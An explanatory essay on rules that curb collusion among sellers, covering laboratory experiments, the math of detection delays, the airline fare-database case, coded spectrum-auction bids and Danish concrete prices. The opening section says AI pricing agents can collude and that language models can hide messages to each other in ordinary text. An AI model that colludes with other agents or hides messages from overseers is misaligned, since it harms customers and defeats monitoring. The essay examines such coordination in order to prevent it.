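# Interaction rules as a way to prevent harmful coordination among AI agents

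## How rivals coordinate, and what interaction rules can change

Collusion is cooperation among parties who are supposed to compete with or check one another, at the expense of the people who depend on them to do so. Economists have studied it mainly among firms that sell similar products. Companies now let AI agents set prices, trade and review each other's work, and these agents can collude even if nobody told them to. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes two forms of this: pricing algorithms that settle on high prices in simulated markets, and language models that hide messages to each other inside ordinary text.

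Efforts to prevent this can target the agents or the setting in which they interact. Agent-side measures change an agent's training, prompt or underlying model. Interaction rules determine how often agents may act, what they see of each other, how the market clears their orders, which channels they may use, what happens after a breach, and who takes part. Governments and exchanges have long used such rules on human traders, partly because they cannot change the traders themselves.

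An experiment with human sellers gives some idea of how much effect a single rule can have. In *Frequency of Interaction, Communication and Collusion*, Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo (2019) paired participants in a laboratory at Tilburg University as the only two sellers in a market. Each seller chose to produce 3 or 4 units and saw only the price, not the other's choice. The price was 12 minus their total output, plus a random shock that moved it by 1 or more 44% of the time. If both produced only 3 units, each earned an average of 2 points a round. If both produced 4, each earned nothing. If one produced 4 and the other 3, the first earned 4 points and the second lost 1.

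Sellers held back about 25% of the time when the pairs could not talk, and 71% of the time when the experimenters let them chat in writing for two minutes before play began. The market was otherwise the same. The sellers' messages were not binding, and they could not send any once play had started.

This small market is enough to fix most of the vocabulary. It is a Cournot market, meaning that sellers choose quantities; in a Bertrand market they choose prices. The competitive price, or Nash price, is the one at which no seller gains by changing its own price (or, here, its own output) alone in a single round. With both sellers producing 4 units, that price is 4 on average. The monopoly price maximises the sellers' joint profit, and here it is 6. Any price above the competitive one is supracompetitive. The collusion index places average profit on a scale between the two benchmarks:

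index = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Sellers who average 1.5 points each in the Tilburg market score 0.75 on the index, which measures an outcome but not its cause. Sellers can earn high profits because they have not yet learned how to compete, and those profits disappear once one of them does. Tacit collusion, in which rivals keep prices high without an agreement by watching and responding to each other, is more durable. It usually relies on a reward-punishment scheme, in which a seller keeps prices high while its rivals do the same and responds to a price cut with a period of low prices.

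Tacit collusion is awkward for the law because it involves no agreement. Awaya and Krishna (2014), in *On Tacit versus Explicit Collusion*, point out that antitrust law distinguishes sharply between tacit and explicit collusion, while the theory of repeated games, the standard tool for studying both, does not. A ban on secret agreements does little to stop sellers who can collude without one. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) makes the same point about learning algorithms, noting that regulators have traditionally looked for a deal and that with algorithms there may be none to find. Interaction rules are attractive partly because they can work without proof of what the sellers intended.

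### Terms, detection and punishment

To keep prices up, rivals have to settle on terms, notice when someone departs from them, and make departing unprofitable. Idowu and colleagues list conditions that make this easier, including a small group that meets repeatedly, large mutual gains, high barriers to entry and weak outside monitoring. A given interaction rule usually affects one of these three tasks more than the others.

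Agreeing on terms is hard because many prices could work and the sellers must all choose the same one. The Tilburg chats were largely about this, and more than 90% of them contained an agreement about how to play. The obvious response is to limit communication channels, and a rule can have an effect without closing a channel completely. In the pricing experiment in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion* (Cooper and Kühn, 2014), credible threats to punish cheating helped collusion most, and promises also helped. When the experimenters restricted players to a limited set of messages, the players made no credible threats, even though the set allowed them to threaten punishment. *The Relative Efficacy of Price Announcements and Express Communication for Collusion* (2016) compared free written chat with bare, non-binding price announcements. Chat produced coordination on high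 prices in every market structure tested. Where the firms differed from one another, announcements alone raised prices somewhat, but with little sign that the firms were coordinating.

Regulators have also restricted communication between real companies in this way. Idowu and colleagues cite the container shipping case, in which the European Commission made shipping lines stop publishing non-binding statements of future prices but did not fine them.

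How easily a cartel can detect cheating depends on what its members can see. In an open ascending auction, every bidder sees every bid, so a bidder can signal what it wants and retaliate at once against anyone who competes for it. With sealed bids, a cartel member can undercut the agreed price and win the contract before the others know. Auction designers who worry about cartels therefore tend to recommend sealed bids.

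Sellers' ability to punish a rival for cheating on a collusive arrangement depends on how fast and how hard they can respond, so rules on how often they may act affect it. Rules on who may take part also matter, since existing forms of retaliation may not work on a newcomer who never accepted the arrangement. Before 2012, the three French mobile operators had all avoided offering cheap plans that would eat into their own sales, but each launched a low-cost brand after a fourth operator, Free Mobile, entered. A platform or regulator can also punish sellers for colluding. Idowu and colleagues treat such sanctions separately from market design, but a platform's penalty for a breach is as much an interaction rule as a requirement that bids be sealed.

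### How long a delay sellers can tolerate

The simplest proposal for slowing collusion is to delay the information rivals get about each other. If a rival that cheats can profit for longer before the others notice, cheating should be more profitable and collusion should break down sooner. A short calculation shows how much delay this requires.

Suppose each seller earns C per round while all collude, N per round under competition, and D per round while it undercuts and nobody has noticed, with D greater than C and C greater than N. A seller values a unit of profit in the next round at δ units today, where δ is a number between 0 and 1; the closer to 1, the more patient the seller. Rivals notice a deviation after k rounds and then compete forever. Colluding is worth

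C / (1 − δ).

Deviating brings D for k rounds and N from then on, which is worth

[D(1 − δ^k) + N·δ^k] / (1 − δ).

Colluding is at least as good when C ≥ D(1 − δ^k) + N·δ^k. Rearranging gives

δ^k ≥ (D − C) / (D − N).

The right-hand side is the gain from cheating divided by the total the cheater would lose once the others notice. The left-hand side shrinks as the delay grows.

When n identical sellers of the same product collude on price, they share the monopoly profit M, so C is M/n. A seller who slightly undercuts the others takes the whole market, so D is nearly M. Competition drives profit to zero, so N is 0. The right-hand side becomes 1 − 1/n, and the longest delay that collusion survives is as follows.

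| Sellers | Threshold 1 − 1/n | Longest lag, δ = 0.9 | Longest lag, δ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 6 rounds | 692 rounds |
| 3 | 0.67 | 3 rounds | 405 rounds |
| 5 | 0.80 | 2 rounds | 223 rounds |
| 10 | 0.90 | 1 round | 105 rounds |

Adding sellers makes collusion considerably harder to sustain, but adding delay has very little effect once sellers are patient. Sellers who reprice often are effectively patient because almost no time passes between rounds. At an interest rate of 10% a year, two sellers can sustain collusion with a detection lag of up to 6.9 years, however many rounds occur in that period. Ten sellers can sustain it with a lag of about one year. A rule that hides prices for an hour or a week therefore imposes far too short a delay to prevent collusion.

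The calculation makes collusion look easier to sustain than it is in some respects. It assumes that sellers can punish cheating forever. If a price war lasts only a set number of rounds, longer delays require much longer wars. For example, with two sellers and δ at 0.9, a two-round war is enough to deter cheating discovered after one round, but deterring cheating that stays hidden for six rounds takes a 21-round war. A rule that shortened price wars would therefore have more effect in combination with a delay than either would alone. Sellers may also be less patient than the interest rate suggests, since δ should include the chance that the market, or the agent, will no longer be there next round. And the condition shows only that collusion could hold, not that sellers would ever reach it. The Tilburg market has a threshold of exactly one half (D is 4, C is 2 and N is 0), which its sellers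 would comfortably exceed if they could see each other's output, but without chat they still mostly failed to cooperate.

Still, in this model a short delay hardly deters patient sellers from colluding. If short delays do reduce collusion in practice, they must work in some other way, perhaps by leaving sellers unsure what a rival did, or by making it harder for an algorithm to learn that a price cut brings retaliation.

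### Noise, and why slower can be worse

The calculation also assumes that everybody knows for certain what happened once the delay is over, a condition economists call perfect monitoring. Posted prices on a website come close to it. Under perfect monitoring, speed helps those who want to cooperate. Bigoni and colleagues cite a supporting laboratory experiment by Friedman and Oprea (2012), in which pairs playing a prisoner's dilemma cooperated at a median rate of 90% when they could change their moves almost continuously, and hardly ever when they could change them only once.

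In many markets, sellers see only a price or their own sales, and a bad month may mean that a rival cheated or that demand was weak. Colluders then have to treat bad results as evidence of cheating, because otherwise cheating would go unpunished. As a result, price wars break out from time to time even when nobody has cheated. These false alarms repeatedly reduce the profits from collusion, and timing affects them in ways that the simple condition doesn't capture.

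*Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) was the first to show that speeding up interaction can make cooperation harder. It separates three changes that all look like speeding things up: a lower interest rate, a shorter period over which actions stay fixed, and a shorter lag before partners receive the accumulated information. When partners can observe each other's actions perfectly, the three changes are equivalent. When monitoring is noisy, a lower interest rate still helps cooperation, but if the rate is already low, shortening the period or the lag hurts cooperation. Releasing information late and in bundles can therefore make cooperation easier.

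Suppose, for example, that two partners see a bad signal in 10% of rounds when both do their share and in 20% when one of them shirks, and that they fight after every bad signal. Shirking raises the chance of a fight by ten percentage points, so to deter it, the loss from a fight must be ten times what a partner gains by shirking for one round. But even when both do their share, fights break out in 10% of rounds, so the expected loss per round is as large as the gain from shirking.

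Suppose now that someone withholds the signals and releases them two rounds at a time, and the partners fight only if both are bad. Shirking in one round raises the chance of a fight from 1% to 2%, so the fight must do ten times as much harm as before to deter it. But mistaken fights happen only once in a hundred pairs of rounds, so the expected loss over two rounds is the same as it was for one. Longer bundles reduce the loss per round further, until the partners have no punishment severe enough to deter shirking. The signals must be withheld because a partner who saw a good first signal would know that no fight could follow and would shirk in the second round.

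The result therefore depends on noisy signals, patient partners and severe punishments that the partners can threaten each other with. Where those conditions hold, a regulator who replaces a live data feed with a monthly bulletin may help the colluders.

In *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* (2007), Sannikov and Skrzypacz studied two firms that choose how much of an identical good to produce and see only a noisy market price. They proved that collusive profits vanish as the firms adjust output more and more often. They assumed that new information arrives continuously, in small noisy movements with no sudden events, that firms can respond to it quickly, and that the price depends only on total supply, so nobody can tell which firm overproduced.

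When firms move more often, the gain from cheating for one move falls in proportion to the time between moves. But such a short interval also provides very poor evidence of cheating, and the rate of false alarms per move needed to deter it falls only roughly with the square root of the interval. If firms move a hundred times as often, the gain from cheating once drops to a hundredth, but the false-alarm rate drops only to about a tenth. In the limit, price wars wipe out all the gains from collusion. Side payments between the firms do not solve this problem, because firms cannot use a single shared signal to reward one firm for restraint without undermining the other's incentives.

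The firms would like to ignore the latest price and wait until they have more evidence. But a firm that can see the early evidence will act on it, and because each firm knows the other will, the plan fails.

In Sannikov and Skrzypacz's worked example, with an interest rate of 10%, full collusion would raise profits 12.5% above the competitive level. Firms that move 100 times a year can gain at most 1.5%, a collusion index of roughly 0.12. Profits also fall when firms move very rarely, because a firm can then gain a lot from one round of cheating. A cartel therefore profits most when firms move at an intermediate frequency.

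Sannikov and Skrzypacz illustrate the problem with the cartel in lysine, an amino acid. Its members first tried to hold a target price. When the price fell, the European firms blamed the American producer ADM, which was in fact overproducing, but nobody could tell from the price alone who was at fault. The cartel then had a trade association collect each company's output every month. A company that had sold more than its allotment would have to buy from those that had sold less. Members now received information monthly instead of continuously and could see which company had overproduced, so two of the three assumptions behind the impossibility result no longer held.

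Interaction rules that slow agents down may make collusion easier. In Sannikov and Skrzypacz's model, the outcome depends on the slower of two paces, that of the firms' moves and that of the data they receive. Slowing either one can move the market from a pace at which collusion fails to one at which it works. If firms choose their own pace in secret, each picks the fastest available, because being able to react always helps the firm that can do it, and collusion collapses. If each could observe the other's choice, they would settle on an intermediate pace. On this reasoning, a regulator who imposes the same moderate interval on every firm supplies the commitment that the firms could not make by themselves.

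Bigoni and colleagues tested this theory in an experiment where sellers had to wait one, two or three periods before changing output. They set the parameters so that, in theory, collusion could hold only at two. Without chat, cooperation was low at every pace and the differences were not significant. With chat, cooperation was highest at two periods, as predicted. After adjusting for differences in game length, it was 11 percentage points lower at one period and 13 points lower at three. The sellers seem to have understood the danger of false alarms. Where they could react fastest, 18.5% of chats contained an appeal for leniency after a single low price, compared with 4.8% where they reacted slowest.

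An effect of 11 to 13 points is financially meaningful, but it is small compared with the jump from 25% to 71% that two minutes of chat produced. The test was also mild, because it used only three neighbouring speeds and the participants were people, who could choose to be forgiving. It does not settle how software would behave at a thousand moves an hour. For people, timing seems to have the effect the theory predicts, though a modest one.

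### Talk as a substitute for sight

Chat nearly tripled cooperation among the Tilburg sellers, which is surprising in theory. The sellers all saw the same noisy price, and in that case talking does not change the highest profit firms can sustain in the standard equilibrium, because no firm has private information to share. Chat helped the sellers agree on terms, and it seems to have persuaded many to keep cooperating after bad luck, even when strict self-interest favored defecting.

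Communication can also help firms collude when each has different information. Awaya and Krishna, in the 2014 paper and the version published in 2016, study a market where no firm observes its rivals' prices or sales. Each firm sees only its own sales, which are noisy. They identify conditions under which equally patient firms can earn close to monopoly profits if they exchange messages, but must earn well below that if they stay silent. The messages are cheap talk, meaning that they are unverifiable and non-binding.

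Unverifiable sales reports can help rivals coordinate because a firm that cheats has difficulty making its false report match the others. While firms charge the same price, good and bad months tend to hit all of them at once, so their sales are correlated. A secret price cut weakens this correlation. The firm that makes it gains customers but can no longer guess what its rivals are selling, so it does not know what to report. If the reports disagree, the firms start a price war. The scheme depends on monitoring that is private and noisy, and on sales that are closely correlated when prices are equal and much less so when they differ. Firms that can already see each other's prices have little need for it.

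Field evidence that fits this picture comes from American airlines, which the Justice Department accused in 1992 of colluding through a shared fare database. Aryal, Ciliberto and Leyden (2021), in *Coordinated Capacity Reductions and Public Communication in the Airline Industry*, searched transcripts of 11 airlines' quarterly investor calls from 2002 to 2016 for executives talking about "capacity discipline", the industry's phrase for holding back seats. In markets where all the legacy carriers (the older network airlines) had used such language, the number of seats was about 2% lower and fares were higher. The drop in seats was more than half of the average change in capacity in comparable markets where the airlines had not talked this way.

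Aryal and colleagues tested whether airlines cut seats simply because they expected weak demand and told their investors so. An airline did not cut seats when it was the only one talking about discipline. Nor did airlines cut seats on routes that they had to themselves, or on routes where all but one of the legacy carriers had talked. If expected weak demand explained the cuts, they should have appeared in all of these cases. The evidence is still a correlation, and it cannot separate talk that helps airlines find terms from talk that helps them monitor each other. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that executives were only informing shareholders. It also shows how a channel can serve two audiences, since securities regulation encourages these calls for the sake of investors and rivals can listen in.

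If communication substitutes for monitoring, limiting it should hurt a cartel most where members can observe little of each other's behavior. Penn State's *Collaborative research communication cartels and collusion*, a summary of a project that builds on Awaya and Krishna's work, suggests having firms exchange sales figures yearly instead of quarterly. This proposal is in tension with the results on bundling. A yearly figure arrives later but is less noisy than a quarterly one, and the lysine cartel chose periodic figures because they worked better than a stream of prices. The rule looks most promising where the exchange is the firms' main source of information about each other and a year of undetected cheating would be very profitable. In a market with two patient sellers, a one-year delay is well within the 6.9 years they can tolerate.

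## Airline fares: removing signals from a shared price database

Around 1990, the large US airlines sent their fare changes to a company they jointly owned, the Airline Tariff Publishing Company (ATP), which passed them on to travel agents' booking systems and to the other airlines. In December 1992 the Department of Justice sued ATP and eight airlines, alleging that the airlines had negotiated fare increases through this database. All of them settled. The airlines kept the database and could still see each other's current fares, but they gave up most of the features that the government believed they had used as signals. The case therefore tests a narrow interaction rule that removes messages between rivals but leaves their prices public.

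### What the database carried

For each fare, an airline gave ATP the amount, the routing, the restrictions and a short code for the type of ticket, such as F for first class. It could also attach up to two footnotes. According to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (1992), airlines signaled mainly through three features of these footnotes. The first ticket date was the future day a fare was due to go on sale, and the last ticket date was the day a current fare was due to end. The footnote designator was a label, such as "A" or "32", that identified the footnote. An airline could mark fares in many cities as a package by giving them the same designator.

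Neither date was binding, and the airline could move either one earlier or later or withdraw the fare. Airlines filed changes at least once every working day, so an airline could post a fare that nobody could yet buy, watch how its rivals responded and revise it without losing any sales.

ATP's database in effect gave the airlines a back channel, although nothing in it was secret. Travel agents received the data through computer reservation systems, which showed one route at a time, usually for a particular flight on a particular day, and left out the footnote designators. The airlines ran the data through programs that sorted all the changes and produced daily reports in which linked fares stood out. Anne Bingaman, who headed the department's antitrust division, told reporters that every proposal with the same footnote tag would appear on a printout on the desks of executives at all the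 competing airlines (Roanoke Times, 1994).

### How the airlines allegedly bargained

The government alleged that between April 1988 and May 1990 the airlines used these devices to raise fares and end discounts. To raise fares, an airline filed higher prices on a set of routes with a first ticket date perhaps two weeks away. It put a last ticket date on the fares being replaced and marked all of these fares, old and new, with the same designator. Rivals filed the same increases with the same date if they agreed, or different amounts or routes if they disagreed. The first airline could then revise its filing.

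If some airlines were still holding out as the date approached, the others postponed the increase. It took effect, and the lower fares disappeared, only once every significant competitor had filed the same fares on the same routes for the same day. The Department of Justice's *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company, et al* (1994) quotes a Continental employee who explained that airlines could delay an increase "again and again until we have the full cooperation" of the other carriers. To pressure a holdout, the others cut fares on routes that mattered to it and offered to remove the cuts if it agreed to the increase.

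Bargaining over discounts often linked two routes. In April 1989 American offered discounts on a few flights a day between its hubs in Dallas and Chicago. Delta, facing low demand on that route, offered the same discounts on all of its flights. American then did three things:

- It matched Delta on all of its own Dallas–Chicago flights, but with a last ticket date only a few days away.
- It refiled its original discount, limited to two flights, with a first ticket date in the future.
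- It filed the same low fares between Dallas and Atlanta, both Delta hubs, with the same designator and last ticket date as on Dallas–Chicago.

The government read this as an offer to withdraw the Atlanta discounts if Delta limited the Chicago ones. A Delta pricing employee called American's Atlanta fares an "obvious retaliation". Delta withdrew its discounts and refiled them for only two flights. American then withdrew the Atlanta fares before their last ticket date. The price of a round trip between Dallas and Chicago rose by as much as $138 for many travelers.

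Such exchanges could also fail. McGraw Hill's *When is Price "Signaling" Really Price Fixing?*, a textbook summary of reports in the Wall Street Journal, recounts testimony by Steven Elkins, a marketing director at Northwest. When Northwest cut fares on night flights from Minneapolis, Continental cut fares in important Northwest markets for a day or two. Elkins took this as a message to stop. Northwest kept its night fares and responded by briefly offering cheap fares out of Houston, a city essential to Continental.

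Airlines had little need for footnotes to detect cheating, because current fares were public and an airline could check the reservation systems to see whether a rival was selling discounted seats. Agreeing on fares was harder because they served thousands of routes at different costs, and each wanted higher fares at its own hubs, where its market share and profits tended to be greatest. By linking routes, an airline could accept a fare it disliked on one route in return for a fare it wanted on another.

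Designators also made punishment clearer. With so many fares changing, an airline could mistake a rival's retaliatory cut for new cheating and respond with a cut of its own. A label that tied the cut to a particular offense made such accidental price wars less likely. In laboratory markets, price announcements alone promote collusion much less than free written chat does. ATP was nominally a system for announcing prices, but it was closer to chat because airlines could use it to make counteroffers, propose package deals and explain punishments.

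### The overcharge and the settlement

The department said it had found more than 50 agreements covering hundreds of routes. Bingaman put the cost to travelers at up to $1.9 billion from 1988 through 1992. According to the Roanoke Times, this figure came from multiplying $8 a ticket by the millions of tickets sold, which implies about 240 million tickets. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Files Price Fixing Suit Against Eight Airlines* (1992) valued the domestic industry at $40 billion, presumably a year, so the overcharge would have been around 1% of what passengers paid over the five years. An economist hired by the government studied 29 of the 400 routes affected by a single agreement and concluded that passengers on those 29 had paid at least $11 million too much.

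No court ever tested these figures. The airlines denied breaking the law and settled without admitting guilt. The government had no legal authority to seek refunds, but passengers had brought their own class action, in which the airlines also denied wrongdoing. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that a judge approved a $458 million settlement of that case, most of it in coupons for future flights.

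The department brought a civil case rather than a criminal one partly because of the database's history. Before deregulation, the Civil Aeronautics Board had required airlines to file fare changes in advance for official review. A jury might have doubted that continuing to do so was a crime.

United and USAir accepted a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce, on the day the government sued. The other six airlines and ATP agreed to a nearly identical one in March 1994. Its main restrictions on the airlines were as follows.

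| Device | Rule for the airlines | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| First ticket dates | No use at all | None |
| Last ticket dates | No use in general | Sales advertised to the public; matching another airline's dated fare on the same or a nearby route |
| Footnote designators | No empty footnotes, and no two designators for the same content | Footnotes with real content, such as travel dates |
| Tags and fare codes | No tags visible to other airlines; codes may give only the fare class and conditions | None |
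| Fares that no customer would choose | No fares intended solely to inform rivals of plans | Fares with another legitimate use |

The decree also barred ATP from showing fare changes to airlines before sending those changes to the reservation systems, and from updating the airlines more often than at least one reservation system updated its own data. In effect, this stopped airlines from seeing a rival's fare before customers could buy it.

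Under these rules, an airline that wanted to propose a higher fare had to charge it, and risked losing customers to any rival that refused to follow. The decree still let an airline consider public information about rivals' fares and offer any fare on any route in response. It also allowed general public statements about future fares, if they gave no effective dates and no amounts for particular routes. It covered only fares, but executives on later investor calls talked about capacity.

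### The defense of advance notice

The airlines argued that the practices had benefited customers. American's general counsel, Anne McNamara, said this when the company settled, and added that the practices were legal. The argument has some force in principle, because travelers who know that a fare is about to rise can buy early, and those who know that a sale is coming can wait. Michael London, a traveler who also owned shares in one of the airlines, sent the only public comment on the 1994 decree. His travel agent had searched the system for reduced fares due to start later, and he had planned trips around them.

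The Department of Justice published London's letter and its reply in a second notice, also titled *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company, et al* (1994). The department told him that airlines could still offer cheaper fares for travel in a quieter month, as long as customers could buy them immediately. It would stop only fares that nobody could buy yet, which it considered too unreliable for anyone planning a purchase.

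The government's data supported that reply. According to the Department of Justice, which was the plaintiff, ticket dates were wrong 54% of the time. Fares stayed on sale for 15 days or more after their supposed last day 28% of the time, and airlines withdrew them early 13% of the time. One would expect such errors if airlines kept moving the dates as they bargained.

Carlton, Gertner and Rosenfield (1997) defend public pricing more broadly in *Communication Among Competitors*. They opposed treating electronic price posting as automatically illegal and wanted courts to weigh its effects in each industry. In one of their examples, two petrol stations across the road from each other can collude tacitly because each sees the other's price and can match it at once. Talk between the stations would do little additional harm, while a ban on posting prices would leave drivers poorly informed and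 might not improve matters.

Communication could make much more difference to airlines than to two petrol stations, because the airlines had thousands of routes and conflicting preferences. The decree also left current fares public, which is the part of price posting that customers most need.

Customers seem to have lost little. Travel agents and consumer advocates had feared that people would miss sales if airlines could not state the end dates. By March 1994 the airlines had followed the rules for more than a year, and travel agents told the Los Angeles Times that few customers had complained (*Six Airlines Settle Suit Over Fares*, 1994). Thomas Nulty, who ran a travel agency, said he could not think of a single problem. This evidence is anecdotal, but it carries some weight because travel agents had been among the rule's critics.

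### What happened to fares

The main study of the effect on fares, *Did the Airline Tariff Publishing Case Reduce Collusion?* (Miller 2010), compares fare changes in market segments that the case was more likely to affect with changes in segments it was less likely to affect. This helps separate the effect of the case from factors that affected all airlines, such as fuel costs or a recession, to the extent that fares in the two groups would otherwise have changed similarly.

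Prices fell in response to the investigation and rose again after the settlement, while the number of tickets sold in the affected markets declined. Strong demand is a poor explanation for this pattern because it would normally have raised both prices and sales. Miller concluded that the case had "at best a temporary effect" on collusion.

Miller also examined multimarket contact, the extent to which the same airlines compete on many routes. It helps rivals collude because an airline that cuts fares on one route can expect retaliation on others, as Delta did in Atlanta. She found that the importance of multimarket contact declined and then recovered. The recovery suggests the airlines had regained a means of punishing each other. A general rise in fares would explain it less well.

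Fares rose again while the ban was still in force, so the ban was not enough to keep them down. The airlines may have cut fares because they were under investigation, then raised them once the settlement removed the threat of a trial. Or they may have found other ways to signal. Miller's results fit either explanation, but there is direct evidence that the airlines did find other ways to signal.

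### Signaling with real fares

By July 1993, seven months after the government sued, the Wall Street Journal was reporting that many carriers raised fares on Friday night and over the weekend, when they sold few tickets, and lowered them on Monday if rivals had not followed. In McGraw Hill's examples, fares rose one weekend and stayed up, and a 5% rise in full coach fares the next weekend also held. A weekend later, many carriers raised advance-purchase fares by 5% but reversed the increase on Monday because some airlines had not matched it. Passengers who had bought those tickets over the weekend paid 5% more.

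Trying a fare increase over the weekend put less revenue at risk than trying it for a full week, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an airline earns a tenth of its weekly revenue over the weekend and loses all of it when it raises fares alone. A failed attempt then costs 10% of a week's revenue, whereas it cost nothing when airlines could use first ticket dates. A 5% increase that holds and drives few customers away adds about 5% to weekly revenue, so two weeks of success make up for one failed attempt. If the airline had to keep the higher fare for a full week before withdrawing it, a failure could cost a whole week's revenue, which would take 20 weeks of success to recover.

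The government knew about the weekend increases. American had refused the United and USAir decree partly because it did not know which similar practices the decree prohibited. In January 1994 its lawyer, Michael Doyle, sent the department a list of examples, and the department confirmed in writing that the decree allowed them. All the settling airlines relied on these assurances.

In one example, Airline A raises fares on a set of routes by 10% on a Friday. On Saturday, Airline B raises its fares on the same routes by 5%. Both withdraw their increases on Sunday. The next Friday, Airline A raises fares by 5%, Airline B matches it on Saturday, and the higher fares stay. This sequence is a proposal, a counterproposal and an acceptance. The department answered that customers could actually buy these fares, and that the airline publishing an increase risked losing sales for at least 24 hours.

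Another example closely resembles the dispute between American and Delta. Airline A offers a $101 fare on a route important to Airline B. Airline B matches it and also offers $101 on a route important to Airline A. After a day, Airline B withdraws both fares, and Airline A then withdraws its own. The shared $101 amount links the two routes without a footnote. The department accepted this exchange as well, because passengers could buy the tickets while they were on offer.

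The decree had therefore made bargaining slower and somewhat more expensive, but airlines could still propose terms and retaliate. Prices that rivals can see will always reveal something about what a seller wants, and the same problem arises when language-model sellers match each other's prices on a public board. Tom Parsons, the editor of a magazine on cheap fares, told the Los Angeles Times that the rules would work only if the government also banned weekend fare increases. Such a ban would have made failed proposals cost airlines more, but it would also have restricted ordinary price changes, which the department had tried to leave alone.

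### Enforcement and expiry

The government did challenge one substitute for the banned signals. In 2002 American made the advance-purchase requirements on some fares stricter, but only for travel that began after a future date. Customers booking for the near future were unaffected, so American risked little business while it waited to see whether rivals would follow. The department argued that the change was in effect an announcement of future terms. It had warned in 1992 that airlines might begin using travel dates to coordinate fares. But airlines need travel dates to sell seasonal tickets, so the decree did not ban them outright.

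American agreed to pay $3 million and to stop using travel dates when it began or matched a fare increase, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Settles Civil Contempt Claim Against American Airlines Inc* (2004). American called the matter a "technical dispute" and admitted no wrongdoing in a statement published in Breaking Travel News' *American Settles Consent Decree Dispute*. The payment was about a quarter of what passengers had allegedly lost on 29 routes through one of the original agreements, so it was unlikely to deter an airline that expected a similar gain.

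The department announced this settlement on August 6, 2004, four days before the 1994 decree was due to expire. The decree had become final on August 10, 1994, and ran for ten years.

Fare signaling came up again in the 2023 trial over JetBlue's plan to buy Spirit, a low-cost rival. One practice at issue was "flashing", in which an airline briefly posts a fare for a competitor to notice and then withdraws it. Newer pricing tools may make such visible signals less necessary. Modi (2026) argues that airlines' pricing algorithms may let competitors exchange nonpublic fare data, a concern that also arises with rent-setting software. The paper also argues that traditional antitrust tools alone cannot fully deal with the harm.

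### Code bidding in spectrum auctions

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had a similar problem in its auctions of radio spectrum. Firms bid on many regional licenses at once over a series of rounds, and each could see what the others had bid. *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Peter Cramton and Jesse Schwartz, 2002) describes an auction in which some firms put messages in the last digits of their bids.

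US West and McLeod, for example, were competing for a license in Rochester, Minnesota, which was market number 378. Most bids in the auction were in round thousands of dollars, but US West bid $313,378 and $62,378 for two Iowa licenses on which McLeod had been the high bidder. US West made these bids to punish McLeod for competing in Rochester, and used the last three digits to show the reason, much as American had used footnote designators with Delta. McLeod stopped bidding in Rochester.

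Cramton and Schwartz found that only a small fraction of bidders commonly used such codes or retaliatory bids. Those bidders won more than 40% of the spectrum for sale and paid significantly less for it than others. They may have differed from the other bidders in other ways, so their lower prices do not measure the effect of signaling alone.

As the auctioneer, the FCC could change the form of the bids, so it made bidders choose from preset amounts, which left no spare digits for a code. Unlike the decree's ban on fares meant "solely" to inform rivals, this rule did not require officials to judge intent. But a firm could still retaliate by bidding on a competitor's licenses, and the competitor could see who had done it. The FCC later hid bidders' identities during auctions, which made it harder to know whom to punish or who had sent a warning. Hiding identities also withheld information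 that honest bidders might use, such as who was likely to operate the neighboring networks. The same rule could not have worked for air fares, because passengers need to know which airline they are booking.

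## Rivals' data: Danish concrete, Alberta electricity and US rents

Besides hiding bidders' names, as the FCC did, a regulator can limit what rivals learn about each other by controlling how soon sellers' data come out, how detailed they are and who receives them. The Danish competition authority released rivals' data, hoping to lower prices, and stopped after prices rose. Regulators in Alberta's electricity market and the US apartment market cut off data that sellers were already using.

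### Danish concrete and the end of secret discounts

Ready-mixed concrete keeps for only about two hours in the truck, so a Danish builder in the early 1990s could usually choose among fewer than five plants. Sellers rarely changed their public list prices but gave individual customers confidential discounts, which averaged between 25% and 31%. The Competition Council, Denmark's antitrust authority, thought builders would bargain harder if they knew what others paid. A 1990 law required it to promote competition through the "largest possible transparency".

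In October 1993 the Council decided to collect invoices from 18 plants in three regions and publish the results about once a quarter. For two common grades of concrete, it named each plant and gave the plant's list price, its average price and the average of its five lowest prices. The figures were typically three months old.

Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, found that the average price of the two grades then rose by 19% between January and October 1994 before leveling off. Consumer prices rose by 1.9% between the same months. The region around Aarhus, Denmark's second-largest city, had about 70% of the weight in this average price and the steepest increase.

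Four plants in the study supplied nearly all the concrete around Aarhus. Their prices rose by 20–25% between April and July 1994. Individual prices initially differed from the mean by up to 30%, but by only 2–4% by late 1995. The lowest prices rose toward the averages as sellers abandoned their largest discounts.

The timing fits the publication schedule. The Council released January's prices on April 8, too late to have much effect on what sellers charged in April. By July, sellers had had three months to study them.

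Danish construction was recovering from a recession in 1994, so stronger demand was an obvious alternative explanation for the price increase. Concrete production grew by almost 20% that year but stayed below its 1991 level. In 1987 the industry had produced over 50% more than in 1994 while using only about 41% of its production capacity and 62% of its delivery capacity, so capacity shortages are unlikely to have driven prices up. Costs do not explain the increase either, since wages and energy prices hardly changed and cement, the main raw material, became cheaper. As the prices of the two published grades rose, they also diverged from the average price of all Danish concrete, whereas a general increase in demand or costs would normally have affected every grade.

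Prices rose much less in the other two regions, where publication gave sellers less useful information about their rivals. The Council sampled only half the plants around Copenhagen, so sellers there still could not see many of their rivals' prices. In Northern Jutland the sampled plants were far apart and may have had little local competition to begin with.

The evidence is circumstantial. Albaek and colleagues had seven quarterly observations, no prices from before publication began and none from regions that the Council left out. The Council had some earlier prices but refused to release them because it had not collected them for publication. Prices might therefore have been rising before publication began. But it is hard to find a reason other than publication why two major producers with plants about two kilometers apart raised their prices by 25% in tandem.

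The Council gave sellers credible price data that they would have struggled to produce themselves. A seller that gives secret discounts has a reason to lie about them, so rivals could not simply trust each other's reports, but they could trust invoices collected by a public authority. Patient sellers could easily tolerate the three-month delay.

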